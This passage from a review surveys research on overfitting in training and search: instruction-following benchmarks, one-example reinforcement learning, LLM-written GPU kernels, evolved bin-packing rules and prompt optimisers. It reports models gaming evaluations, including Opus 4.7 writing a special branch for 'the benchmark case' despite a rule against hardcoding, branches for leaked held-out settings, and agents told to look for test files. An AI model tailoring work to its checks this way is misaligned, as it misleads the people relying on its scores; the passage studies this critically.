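*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which tests models on 58 new types of instruction. One requires two statements for every question in the answer, and another requires every nth word to be in French. The 300 prompts came from real users and had never been released, so models could not have trained on them. TÜLU 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time,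 scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit strongly to IFEval's constraints. The difference of more than 50 points overstates the problem, however, because they deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench. A model trained on neither set would probably also do worse on IFBench. The models' developers also used different training methods and mostly unpublished data, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from training on the types of constraint in IFEval.

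A comparison of two training methods avoids this difficulty. Pyatkin and colleagues trained two copies of the same version of TÜLU 3, one with GRPO and the other with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Both used the same prompts, constraints and checkers. The GRPO copy led by ten points on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints (89.7% to 79.7%), but by only 1.3 points on IFBench, which tests new ones (30.6% to 29.3%).

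Another experiment kept the types of constraint the same and changed only the numbers in them. For instance, models were trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's range gave scores about as good as training on the test's range alone, or better.

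More varied training also helped models follow new types of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues added 29 training types, none of them in IFBench, to IFEval's 25. Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints generalised better than those trained on prompts with up to three, although no prompt in either test has more than three. Their final version of TÜLU 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, a larger gain on the constraints it had not practised. Some of that transfer may be due to the choice of training types, since the researchers designed them to cover skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying.

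*VerIF* (2025) reports a similar result with less varied training data, which covered five broad types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. Scores still improved for most of the constraint types in IFEval, including some absent from the training data, but they improved more for the types the data covered.

Training on checkers also made the model's answers worse in general, which more constraints would not have prevented. The final TÜLU model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the prompt contained a maths problem and asked for certain words to appear, and the model just repeated the words over and over. The checker tested the constraints but not the answer, so this is a misspecified reward like the one that produced Karl Sims's falling creatures. Adding a reward for general quality raised the AlpacaEval score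 to 31.6, but the IFBench score was then only 30%.

### Training on a single maths problem

If small training sets are so dangerous, training a language model on a single problem ought to be useless. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and compared different training sets on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and on an average of six maths benchmarks:

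| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The set of 1,209 problems included the single training problem, so the other 1,208 apparently added almost nothing. To train on one problem, the researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of it and sampled eight answers to each copy, so the model attempted it 1,024 times in every step.

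One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The solution is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. The untrained model could already do nearly all the working, and 58% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70. It's hard to see what mathematics it could have learned from being rewarded for 12.8.

The model eventually overfit. Within 100 steps it was solving its training problem almost every time, but its benchmark average kept rising. When it trained on the sail problem, the average rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, its working on the sail problem became long passages of unintelligible text in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to the test problems remained readable and accurate.

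Wang and colleagues found the single problem by ranking all 1,209 by how much the model's success on each varied during an earlier training run, so finding it initially required the whole set. But careful selection can't be the main explanation, because training on almost every problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

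A better explanation is that the model already had most of the skills and training made it use them. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the format the checker required. For some training problems, this may account for most of the improvement, and Wang and colleagues found that it also explains a large part of the gain from the full set. They also raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from the single problem, by training the model to give more varied output without rewarding correct answers.

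Contamination could also have inflated the scores. The MATH500 problems were public long before Qwen2.5-Math existed, so the model's training data before reinforcement learning may have included some of them, with solutions. Improvement on those problems might then partly reflect better recall. Wang and colleagues report similar improvements for a Llama model, so any explanation specific to Qwen's training data would probably be incomplete. Problems written after a model's release would be a cleaner test, and one of the six benchmarks, the 2025 AIME competition, qualifies, but it has only 30 questions.

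*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem can improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several disciplines worked better than any single natural problem, and better than larger datasets. The paper attributes the gains to the skills and reasoning structure in the sample. These gains are also easier to understand if the problem draws out knowledge the model already has, since one problem could hardly teach it three sciences.

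These results are consistent with those from CoinRun. A CoinRun agent starts with random weights and learns the game only from its training levels. Qwen2.5-Math had learned from an enormous amount of text before it was trained on the sail problem, so its behaviour on other problems did not depend on that one condition. Reinforcement learning only had to push it towards habits that are useful on most maths problems, such as finishing the calculation and stating the result clearly. Training on a single problem would work much less well if the model had to learn a skill it lacked.

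### Do evolution strategies overfit less?

PPO and GRPO are *policy gradient* methods, which vary an agent's actions and reinforce the ones that earned high rewards. Evolution strategies vary the parameters θ instead, so they might arrive at policies that generalise differently. What they increase is not the training score T(θ) but

J(θ) = E[T(θ + σε)],

where ε is a vector of random numbers and σ sets the size of the jitter.

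Suppose one policy scores 100 with its exact parameters but averages 40 when they are changed slightly at random, while another scores 90 and averages 85. Evolution strategies would favour the second policy. This preference should work against policies that depend on exact timing, such as those of the racing cars that bounced off the walls. It would do little against a policy that identifies its level and follows a memorised route, as long as small parameter changes don't disrupt the identification.

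The amount of feedback might also matter, since Gallego's limit grows with it. Evolution strategies typically use less feedback from each run, but they may need more runs to learn the same task. Neither argument is enough to predict how large the difference would be, or even which method would do better in practice.

A direct comparison of evolutionary search and reinforcement learning would train the same network with each method on the same conditions, for the same number of time steps, and compare scores on held-out conditions. None of the experiments above does this. The agents in CoinRun learned with PPO, the Procgen and control studies used PPO and other reinforcement learning algorithms, and the language models learned with GRPO, PPO or DPO. Comparing their gaps with those of the evolved controllers described earlier wouldn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the tasks,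 networks and amounts of training also differed.

For language models, the two methods are also hard to compare on an equal budget. Evolution strategies only need to run the model and score its answers, while policy gradient methods must also calculate how each parameter affected those answers. The same number of sampled answers can therefore take very different amounts of computing time, so a comparison that matches one may not match the other.

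## What happens when language models write the candidate programs?

A language model can also rewrite the programs that a search is trying to improve. FunSearch (2024) prompts a model with some of the better programs found so far to generate a new one. An automatic evaluator scores each new program on a fixed set of problem instances, and the programs that do well go into later prompts. AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar loop. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining code edits proposed by a language model with automated evaluators, and credits such systems with progress on problems such as data-centre scheduling and matrix multiplication.

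The language model replaces the random changes that produced new racing-car controllers, but the search still selects programs by their training score. Unlike random mutation, the model can draw on prior knowledge. It may use this to write correct code for conditions that the evaluator never tests, but it may also infer which conditions the evaluator does test and write a special case for them in a single step.

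### Fifty-three faster GPU programs

Gallego examined both possibilities in 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each task involves writing a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The task starts with a working program, the seed, and has three training configurations, which set details such as the problem size. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each attempted the tasks.

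In every round, the model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed results, and wrote one new program. The evaluator measured the new program's speed on each of three training configurations as a fraction of the highest speed the hardware could sustain. The training score was the geometric mean of these fractions, or zero if any output was wrong. The new program replaced the best one only if it scored higher. After the last round, the best program ran on one held-out configuration, and the model never received those results. The prompts did not ask the models to exploit the benchmark.

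The searches produced 53 wins, meaning champions at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed in training. On the held-out configuration, 37 of them passed the same threshold and 16 failed. An audit sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example | Speed in training (seed = 1) | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to a recognised configuration | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
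| Wrong on a path that never ran in training | 2 | LogUp, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | incorrect output |
| Fitted to the statistics of the training data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Harmless | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The two harmless failures were real improvements that did not show up on the held-out configuration because the seed was already running close to the hardware's limit there.

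Many of the held-out configurations clearly differ from the training conditions, such as by using a different hash function or heavily skewed data. The 30% failure rate therefore describes how often a gain does not hold under a deliberate change. The rate might well be lower on new configurations from the same source as the training ones.

### A branch for the benchmark case

Sumcheck is a step in a cryptographic proof. The program multiplies matching entries from d tables and adds up the products. All three training configurations used d = 2, while the held-out configuration used d = 3 and a different prime modulus.

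In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch for d = 2 that needs only three multiplications per pair of entries and no loop. For any other d, the program uses a general loop. Opus called d = 2 "the benchmark case" in the explanation it wrote alongside the code. The champion was 8.14 times as fast as the seed in training but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out configuration.

A branch for d = 2 would do no harm if the general loop were also fast, but that loop never ran in training, so speeding it up could not raise the score. A more general improvement was possible, since GPT-5.5's champion for the same task was 10.1 times as fast as the seed in training and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out configuration.

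Gallego later repeated Opus's search on this task. The new champion had no branch for d = 2, but the result was similar. It ran at 5.3 times the seed's speed in training and 0.89 times on the held-out configuration. This time Opus had sped up multiplication for the training modulus and left the seed's code for the held-out modulus unchanged. A rule against testing d would therefore have blocked the first shortcut but not this one.

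### A slowdown with no branch at all

Another task uses *carry-less multiplication*, in which additions never carry over to the next digit. The chip has no instruction for it, so the program has to build it from simpler operations. Opus 4.7 rewrote the multiplication subroutine to look up partial results in a 16-entry table. For the training configurations, the compiler inserts three copies of the subroutine into each thread's code, and the champion ran 2.10 times as fast as the seed.

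The held-out configuration multiplies larger numbers and needs 15 copies. The tables then no longer fit into the processor's fastest memory, and the program ran at 0.34 times the seed's speed. Its output was still correct. The code contained no suspicious branches, and none of the explanations Opus wrote over ten rounds mentioned the held-out mode.

Gallego counts this among the nine cases of tuning to a recognised configuration because the program's behaviour depends on the configuration through the compiler. That classification seems doubtful, since the program doesn't recognise anything. The case looks more like that of the controller whose training never included recovering from a skid. The search found a method that suits light use and never tested it under heavy use. Another grader in Gallego's study also put this case in a different category, as fitted to the statistics of the training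 data.

### Wrong answers and uneven data

In the LogUp task, the training configurations used one modulus and the held-out configuration used another. Gemini wrote code for both, but one constant of about nine billion in the code for the held-out modulus was too large by 5. That code never ran during the search, so the evaluator could not reject it.

Opus made a cruder mistake in a statistical sampling task. It wrote a separate version of the program for each training size (8, 16 and 32 dimensions) and used the 32-dimensional version for every other size. The held-out problem had 24 dimensions, and the results were wrong.

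The bucket task requires adding many points into numbered buckets. In training, the points were spread evenly, and Gemini assigned each bucket to a single worker that added its points one after another. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so one worker had a long queue while the others waited. The program has no branch that checks for the training data, but its method relies on the even spread that all the training data shared, just as the networks that ate every other object relied on food and poison alternating.

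The geometric mean can also hide a loss on some of the training configurations. Opus's champion for a magnetism simulation ran at 0.96 times the seed's speed on both of the larger training grids. It won because its gain on the smallest grid outweighed these losses.

### How firm is the failure rate?

Whether a champion "transferred" depends on the threshold of 1.05, so Opus's solution to the bucket task counts as a success even though it fell from 8.36 times the seed's speed in training to 1.18 times on the held-out data. Without the two harmless cases, the failure rate is 14 of 53, or 26%. Four other champions passed only after the task description had given away the held-out configuration. Counting those as failures too would raise the rate to 34%, though some might have passed without that information.

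Timing noise adds to the uncertainty. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), which introduced the ten scientific tasks, reports that held-out speeds can shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the chip's temperature and cache contents. Comparing the champion with the seed in the same session reduces this problem but may not remove it. In a heat-flow task, GPT-5.5's champion matched the seed in training but measured 0.82 times its speed on the held-out configuration. A held-out figure of 0.88 or 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that a program became slower than the seed. But noise of this size can't explain why a program that was eight times as fast as the seed in training lost that gain on the held-out configuration.

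All runs used Apple's M1 Pro chip, with one search for each pair of task and model. Most searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches, one success and the sumcheck failure gave similar results, but the carry-less multiplication win did not recur, as all ten new candidates in that search were slower than the seed.

The causes of the failures are less certain than their number. A language model graded the failures, and Gallego reviewed its grades. A second language model, without seeing the first one's grades, agreed with it on 15 of 21 cases, which were the 16 failures and five champions whose code contained special cases for configurations named in the task description. On the simpler question of whether a case was gamed or benign, the two models agreed on 18.

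### When the task description gives the test away

Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake. One mentioned that the held-out test would use the hash function SHAKE128, and Gemini's champion contained a branch labelled as a fast path for SHAKE128. The champion was 15.7 times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform on a configuration that wasn't in the task description.

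To test the effect of the leaks, Gallego reran all three models on these tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out details removed. With the original descriptions, four of nine champions contained a branch for the held-out configuration. All four branches disappeared without the details. GPT-5.5 did write a special case for one held-out setting it had not been told about, a standard hash width of 32 bytes, but it tuned its code equally well for the other widths, and the champion transferred.

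The effect on held-out speed is much less clear. Overall, seven of nine champions passed with the leak and eight of nine without it. Gallego draws attention to one task, an operation used in the Kyber encryption scheme, where the held-out modulus really changes the arithmetic. The held-out speeds, relative to the seed, were:

| Model | Details disclosed | Details removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | incorrect output | 2.29 |
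| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Gallego interprets GPT-5.5's drop without the leak as a failure to generalise that the leak had hidden. This is plausible, since the program it wrote with the leak had a branch for the held-out modulus, and the one it wrote without the leak was fitted to the training modulus. But the other two models did better without the leak, and each model was run only once per condition. The experiment gives good evidence that such leaks cause models to write special cases, but it doesn't establish how much those special cases inflate the results.

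### Gallego's rules for held-out tests

With three training configurations and this much feedback, the bound Gallego proves can't certify any part of a training score, so the evidence has to come from the held-out run. Gallego draws six rules from the audit for designing that run.

When choosing a held-out configuration, experimenters should check that the task description doesn't reveal it and avoid settings that a model could guess. Cryptographic standards allow only a short list of moduli and hash widths, so a model can write a branch for every one. Unusual problem sizes are harder to guess. Two of GPT-5.5's champions had fast paths for grids with sides of 256, 1,024 or 2,048. Tests on held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed them because neither size is a power of two.

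Gallego also warns against relying on instructions. The sumcheck description forbade hardcoding configuration values, and Opus's champion program complied by reading d at runtime and then checking whether it was 2.

A simple text search for branches that test configuration values is a quick first check, and Gallego recommends it. But it can't find the carry-less multiplication problem or Gemini's wrong constant, so the programs still have to run on held-out configurations. Those runs should measure speed as well as correctness, because all nine champions in the largest category gave correct output on the held-out configuration but eight were slower than the seed.

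The last rule is to report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate. Without the causes, a reader could not tell that two of the 16 failures were harmless, or that four of the 37 successes had seen the answer.

### Evolved rules for packing bins

In *online bin packing*, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Best Fit, a rule people designed decades ago, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch and a later system, Evolution of Heuristics, have both produced rules that beat Best Fit on instances like the ones they trained on.

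*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five of these evolved rules with five hand-designed ones. FunSearch evolved FS1 and FS2 on 20 instances, or possibly five (the paper gives both figures), with item sizes drawn from a single uniform distribution. It evolved FSW on items from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems. Evolution of Heuristics also used Weibull items to evolve its two rules, EoH and EoC.

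The wider benchmark had 6,064 instances in 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. The next table compares results on the training distribution with results on those datasets. Excess bins are the percentage above a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. The figures for the training distribution come from new instances, for FSW and EoH with 10,000 items each:

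| Rule | Excess bins, training distribution | Best Fit on the same instances | Result on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS1 | 2.47% | 4.94% | second of ten overall |
| FS2 | 3.84% | 4.94% | best on one dataset, poor overall |
| FSW | 0.37% | 4.00% | worst on every dataset |
| EoH | 0.56% | 4.00% | never best |

Best Fit ranked first overall, and another rule beat it on only two of the 12 datasets. EoC, the fifth evolved rule, ranked fourth overall and performed best on the one dataset with Weibull items.

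FSW shows how sharply a rule can specialise. On its training distribution, it uses less than a tenth as many excess bins as Best Fit. Across the 12 datasets, however, it used on average 113% more bins than the lower bound, while Best Fit used less than 6% more. FSW came last even on the other dataset with Weibull items, whose distribution had different parameters. Testing it on new instances from the training distribution would not have revealed this weakness, because it does very well on those.

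FS1's code suggests why it held up better. It gives its highest scores to bins that the item would almost fill, and its lowest score to those that would have about eight or nine units left over, a gap that may be hard to use later. All its thresholds are at most about 20 units, so when bins hold thousands of units, most gaps exceed them and FS1 gives nearly all bins the same score. If it then takes the first of these bins, it behaves like First Fit, another good hand-designed rule. FS1 may therefore transfer well partly because its special scoring rules rarely apply in unfamiliar conditions.

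Sim and colleagues also retuned the constants in the evolved rules, which changed the results on the wider benchmark by at most 2.5%, sometimes for the worse. They suggest that no amount of tuning could fix rules this specialised. But they tuned each rule on new instances from its original training distribution. Tuning on a mixture of all 12 kinds of data would have been a fairer test of that claim.

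Specialisation can be useful. FSW would save a lot of bins for a company whose items follow the distribution it was trained on. Sim and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off but want researchers to measure it, because a single FunSearch experiment costs an estimated $800 to $1,400.

### Evolving a set of rules

If no single rule suits every instance, a search could look for several that cover for one another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EoH-S*, evolve a set of ten. They score a set H on m training instances by taking the best result of any rule in the set on each instance, and then averaging:

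F(H) = (1/m) × Σ min f(h, i), with the minimum over all rules h in H.

Here f(h, i) is the percentage by which rule h falls short of a reference solution on instance i. Suppose rule A falls short by 2% on one instance and 10% on another, rule B by 10% and 2%, and rule C by 5% on both. An ordinary search selects C, which has the lowest average. But the pair A and B scores 2%, because on each instance one of the two rules falls short by only 2%.

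In each generation, EoH-S keeps ten of 20 candidates. It starts with the rule with the best average, then repeatedly adds whichever rule lowers F the most. This procedure doesn't always find the best set. In the example, it would start with C and add A or B, for a score of 3.5%. To create new rules, EoH-S sometimes shows the language model the two current rules whose results differ most across the instances and asks for a rule that differs from both.

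Liu and colleagues tested EoH-S on bin packing and on two route-planning problems. In the travelling salesman problem, one route must visit every city. In vehicle routing, several vehicles with limited capacity share the deliveries. The test instances were shifted in various ways. The bin-packing tests used larger bins, for example, and the travelling salesman tests had evenly scattered cities where the training instances had clusters. FunSearch, Evolution of Heuristics and a third system, ReEvo, searched on the same training instances with the same budget of 2,000 candidates. The figures are average shortfalls on held-out instances:

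| Test | Best single rule from the other systems | Best ten rules from another system | EoH-S, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, 1,000 items, capacity 200 | 2.13% | 2.00% | 1.13% |
| Bin packing, 10,000 items, capacity 200 | 1.52% | 1.08% | 0.14% |
| Travelling salesman, 50 cities | 14.2% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Travelling salesman, 500 cities | 18.5% | 15.7% | 11.1% |
| Vehicle routing, 50 stops | 27.4% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
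| Vehicle routing, 200 stops | 25.6% | 17.3% | 18.0% |

The fairest comparison is with ten rules from another system, because any set of ten has more chances to find a good solution than one rule. On the travelling salesman tests, EoH-S's shortfall was 27 to 49% smaller than the best rival set's. Liu and colleagues report 50 to 60%, which their table doesn't support. In vehicle routing, EoH-S did better at three of the four sizes.

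Achieving these scores requires running all ten rules on each instance and keeping the best result. This is easy in route planning, where all ten can be run before the vehicles leave. In online bin packing, each item has to go into a bin immediately, so a company can't pack the same items in ten ways and choose afterwards. It would have to choose a rule in advance, and Liu and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work.

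The advantage also shrank on some established benchmarks. In four of five groups of bin-packing instances, EoH-S beat the best rival set by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But it reduced the shortfall from 13.8% to 9.5% in the fifth group, and from 16.5% to 9.3% on a standard collection of travelling salesman problems.

### Does the model's knowledge protect against overfitting?

Most of the GPU wins transferred, even though each search had only three training configurations. Excluding the four with leaked tests, 19 wins on the cryptographic tasks transferred, and nine of those gained at least as much on the held-out configuration as in training. In one task, the held-out configuration used a different elliptic curve for all the calculations. Opus's champion was 2.70 times as fast as the seed on the training curve and 2.71 times as fast on the new one.

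The LogUp task gives the most direct evidence that a model's knowledge can help. Like Gemini, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the held-out modulus, but GPT-5.5 got the constant right, and its champion was 27.2 times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration. That code never ran during the search, so selection can't have favoured the correct constant, which must have come from what the model knew about the mathematics. A racing-car controller that evolves by random mutation has no such knowledge to draw on in situations it didn't meet during evolution.

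Seleznyov and colleagues propose a more general version of this idea. They had language models write programs that detect false claims by estimating how uncertain another language model is about each claim. The search scored each program on training data from one dataset, PopQA, by the probability that it rated a random false claim as more uncertain than a random true one. On test data from PopQA and eight other datasets, the best evolved programs significantly outperformed the strongest existing method on six of the nine and tied with it on a seventh.

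The prompt had asked for programs that use at most three features of the model's output, but the Claude models regularly used 10 to 30, and their best program was essentially a weighted sum of 36. Fitting that many weights to one dataset would normally lead to overfitting. Seleznyov and colleagues conjecture that the language model's prior knowledge and the discrete nature of evolutionary selection together act as implicit regularisation.

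They did not test this conjecture. In their closest experiment, they took the features from two evolved programs and used logistic regression to choose new weights on the same training data. On the eight other datasets, the new weights were worse by an average of 0.75 percentage points for the first program and better by the same amount for the second. Even a clear result would have left the question open, because the language model had chosen the features in both versions, and its knowledge may matter most in choosing features.

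Other results in the study limit how widely the idea might apply. Longer programs reliably did better only when Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 wrote them, and programs written by the newer Opus 4.6 showed no such pattern. When the researchers applied the programs to a different task, ranking whole answers by quality, many did worse than simple existing methods. The best evolved program was also the best of 30 on the test data, so its lead is probably partly luck.

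A proper test would have to vary the knowledge used to generate programs while keeping the selection the same. For instance, researchers could let a language model and a random mutation procedure modify the same starting programs, select both sets of programs by the same training score, and then compare the held-out scores of champions whose training scores are equal. They could also disguise the names and descriptions in the task, which would hide the code's purpose but still let the model write valid code.

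## Do optimised prompts and agent scaffolds carry over to new tasks?

Developers can improve a language-model agent without changing the model's weights. They can change the prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every task, or the *scaffold* (many researchers say *harness*), the code and tools around the model. The scaffold carries out the model's commands, controls how much of the output the model sees, stores notes and determines when a task is finished. The policy is then the whole agent, and each task is one condition. As with the GPU programs, a language model writes the candidate prompts and scaffolds. But a prompt is in plain English, so that language model can write details of a training task directly into the policy.

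### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, in a paper whose title claims that it can outperform reinforcement learning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, describe the version they tested. Each round has four steps:

1. GEPA picks one of the prompts it has kept, and the agent attempts a small batch of training tasks with it.
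2. A language model called the reflector reads the traces, which record what the agent did and what happened, along with feedback on the results. It then rewrites the prompt.
3. The agent attempts the same batch again with the new prompt. GEPA discards the new prompt unless it scores strictly higher.
4. The agent runs the surviving prompt on validation tasks, and those scores determine how often GEPA picks it in later rounds.

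"Pareto" refers to the way GEPA picks prompts. Suppose prompt A solves validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. Ranking by average score would put B last. GEPA keeps B because no other prompt solves task 4, and drops C because A solves everything that C does. It then picks A three times as often as B, since A leads on three tasks and B on one.

The reflector reads the training tasks in detail, while the validation tasks contribute only scores. The reflector can therefore copy facts into the prompt from the training tasks but not from the validation tasks.

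### A prompt that names its training tasks

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested three optimisers on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent works by typing commands into a terminal. Each optimiser started from the same GPT-5.5 agent and had 200 runs to improve its copy on 12 tasks. They then added 10 new tasks, tested the agents on all 22, and gave each optimiser another 200 runs on the full set.

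GEPA changed only the prompt. Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to edit the scaffold's code. RELAI-VCL can edit both, and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Every agent attempted every task twice in each test:

| Agent | 12 training tasks | All 22 tasks, before the second round | The ten new tasks alone | All 22 tasks, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 56.8% | 10 of 20 runs | 56.8% |
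| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 7 of 20 runs | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 14 of 20 runs | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 13 of 20 runs | 77.3% |

The figures for the ten new tasks can be calculated from the two columns before them. They matter because the 22-task score includes the 12 tasks used for optimisation. GEPA's agent scored only 2.3 points below the original across all 22 tasks, but 15 points below it on the new ones.

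GEPA's prompt suggests why. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second. The first round added three lessons that named particular training tasks and gave exact file paths, error messages and fixes. One told the agent where to put a web page so that a particular server test would find it. The second round kept these and added two more like them. The new tasks included assembling a protein and breaking a cipher, for which advice about one web server is useless.

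The scores alone are much weaker evidence. GEPA's training gain was two runs out of 24, and its loss on new tasks was three out of 20. Two equally good agents would differ by at least three runs out of 20 about 40% of the time by chance. Nobody reran the agent without the task-specific lessons, so it isn't clear that those lessons caused the loss.

Wang and colleagues describe RELAI-VCL as the only method with positive transfer to unseen tasks, but in their own figures Meta-Harness has one more success on the new tasks. Meta-Harness had made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished. Its score fell in the second round because every new candidate did worse than the existing agent. Keeping that agent would have left the score at 68.2%.

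The researchers work at the company that developed RELAI-VCL. One of RELAI-VCL's changes makes the agent look for a task's test files before finishing, and GEPA's web-server lesson includes similar advice. Where an agent can find such files, looking for them could raise scores on every task in the benchmark, including new ones, without helping in ordinary work.

### Five hundred test tasks on new topics

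In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of GEPA. Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. GEPA rewrote two prompts, one for planning and writing the report and one for searching. The researchers used 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one set.

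The reward runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns zero. A correct one earns a weighted average of four scores, which measure whether the cited pages exist, whether they are relevant, whether they support the claims and whether the references are numbered properly. Language models make the harder judgements. GEPA ran three times with different random seeds:

| Run | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on test tasks | Difference |
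|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

All three test gains were clearly above zero, so the prompts carried over to new topics. In the first run, the reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and 287 tasks improved while 147 got worse. But validation overstated the improvement. The validation gain was about 2.6 times the test gain, and the size of the overstatement varied almost fivefold between runs.

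Nearly half of the words in the first run's winning prompts belonged to lists of training questions with their answers and sources. These lists can't have inflated the validation gain by supplying answers, because the validation questions were about other topics. Lumer and colleagues also tested the winning prompts on the 24 training questions themselves, where the gain was only 0.090, close to the 0.079 on new topics.

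An answer list could do little to raise the reward, because the original agent already passed the correctness check on 92% of the training questions and the rest of the reward depended on its citations. Some of the memorised answers were also wrong. A list might help much more if the reward counted only correct answers, or if the agent often answered incorrectly.

Lumer and colleagues attribute most of the overstatement to the winner's curse, and a rough calculation supports them. The effect size they report implies that the change in reward has a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The first run produced six new candidates. If they were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would overstate its gain by about 0.08 on average. The overstatement in the three runs averaged 0.106. The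 candidates were related, so their errors probably weren't independent, but luck of this size could account for much of the overstatement.

A set of general rules carried over. The new prompts told the agent to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the cited page supports the claim and cite only pages from the collection. When Lumer and colleagues deleted the memorised material and kept the rules, the prompts gained 0.047 on 100 test tasks, and the full version gained 0.083. Neither the 0.047 gain nor the difference between the two versions is statistically significant. GEPA had found the rules, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have thought of them, although they call the shortened version a hand-written recipe.

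Detailed feedback seems to have helped GEPA find such rules. The prompts gained 0.075 on 120 test tasks when the reflector received a separate comment on each part of the reward, but lost 0.021 when it received only the total. Each figure is an average of only two runs. Gallego's worst-case bound allows more overfitting as feedback increases, but here the reflector could tell from the extra information which general habit to fix.

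### A gain that stayed on the training tasks

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, compared six optimisers on five kinds of work, with separate tasks for the search, for validation and for the final test. They repeated two of the comparisons with three random seeds. One of these used Qwen3.5 as the model and office-type "knowledge work" as the domain, with 60 search tasks, 36 validation tasks and 50 test tasks:

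| Method | What it changes | Search tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | nothing | 51.1 | 38.0 |
| ACE | notes from experience | 55.6 | 42.0 |
| EvoSkill | reusable skills | 54.4 | 41.3 |
| Self-Harness | scaffold | 52.2 | 41.3 |
| AHE | scaffold | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| Meta-Harness | scaffold | 57.8 | 38.0 |
| RuHarness | scaffold | 58.9 | 50.0 |

Meta-Harness made the second-largest gain on the search tasks but no gain on the held-out tasks. AHE gained less on the search tasks but 9.3 points on the held-out tasks, so choosing between the two by search-task score would have selected the one that didn't improve on held-out tasks.

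Meta-Harness did better outside this one setting. Across all five domains with Qwen3.5, its average score rose by 6.1 points on the search tasks and 2.3 on held-out tasks. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the gains were 6.8 and 6.6. In the same knowledge-work domain, the GLM agent's held-out score rose from 32 to 46, a larger gain than on the search tasks. These wider results are less certain than the three-run averages because they come from single runs, and each knowledge-work test task is worth two points.

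RuHarness, Chen and colleagues' own method, examines failed runs, writes criteria for good behaviour and uses the criteria that best explain the current failures to guide the next change. As the agent improves, it drops criteria that no longer matter and adds new ones. When the researchers froze the criteria after the start, the average held-out score was 44.4, barely above the original agent's 44.2, while the full method reached 53.7. The frozen version still gained about two points on the search tasks. A search guided by outdated feedback therefore seems able to finish without producing anything that transfers, though this comparison also rests on single runs.

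### Sixteen evolved agents

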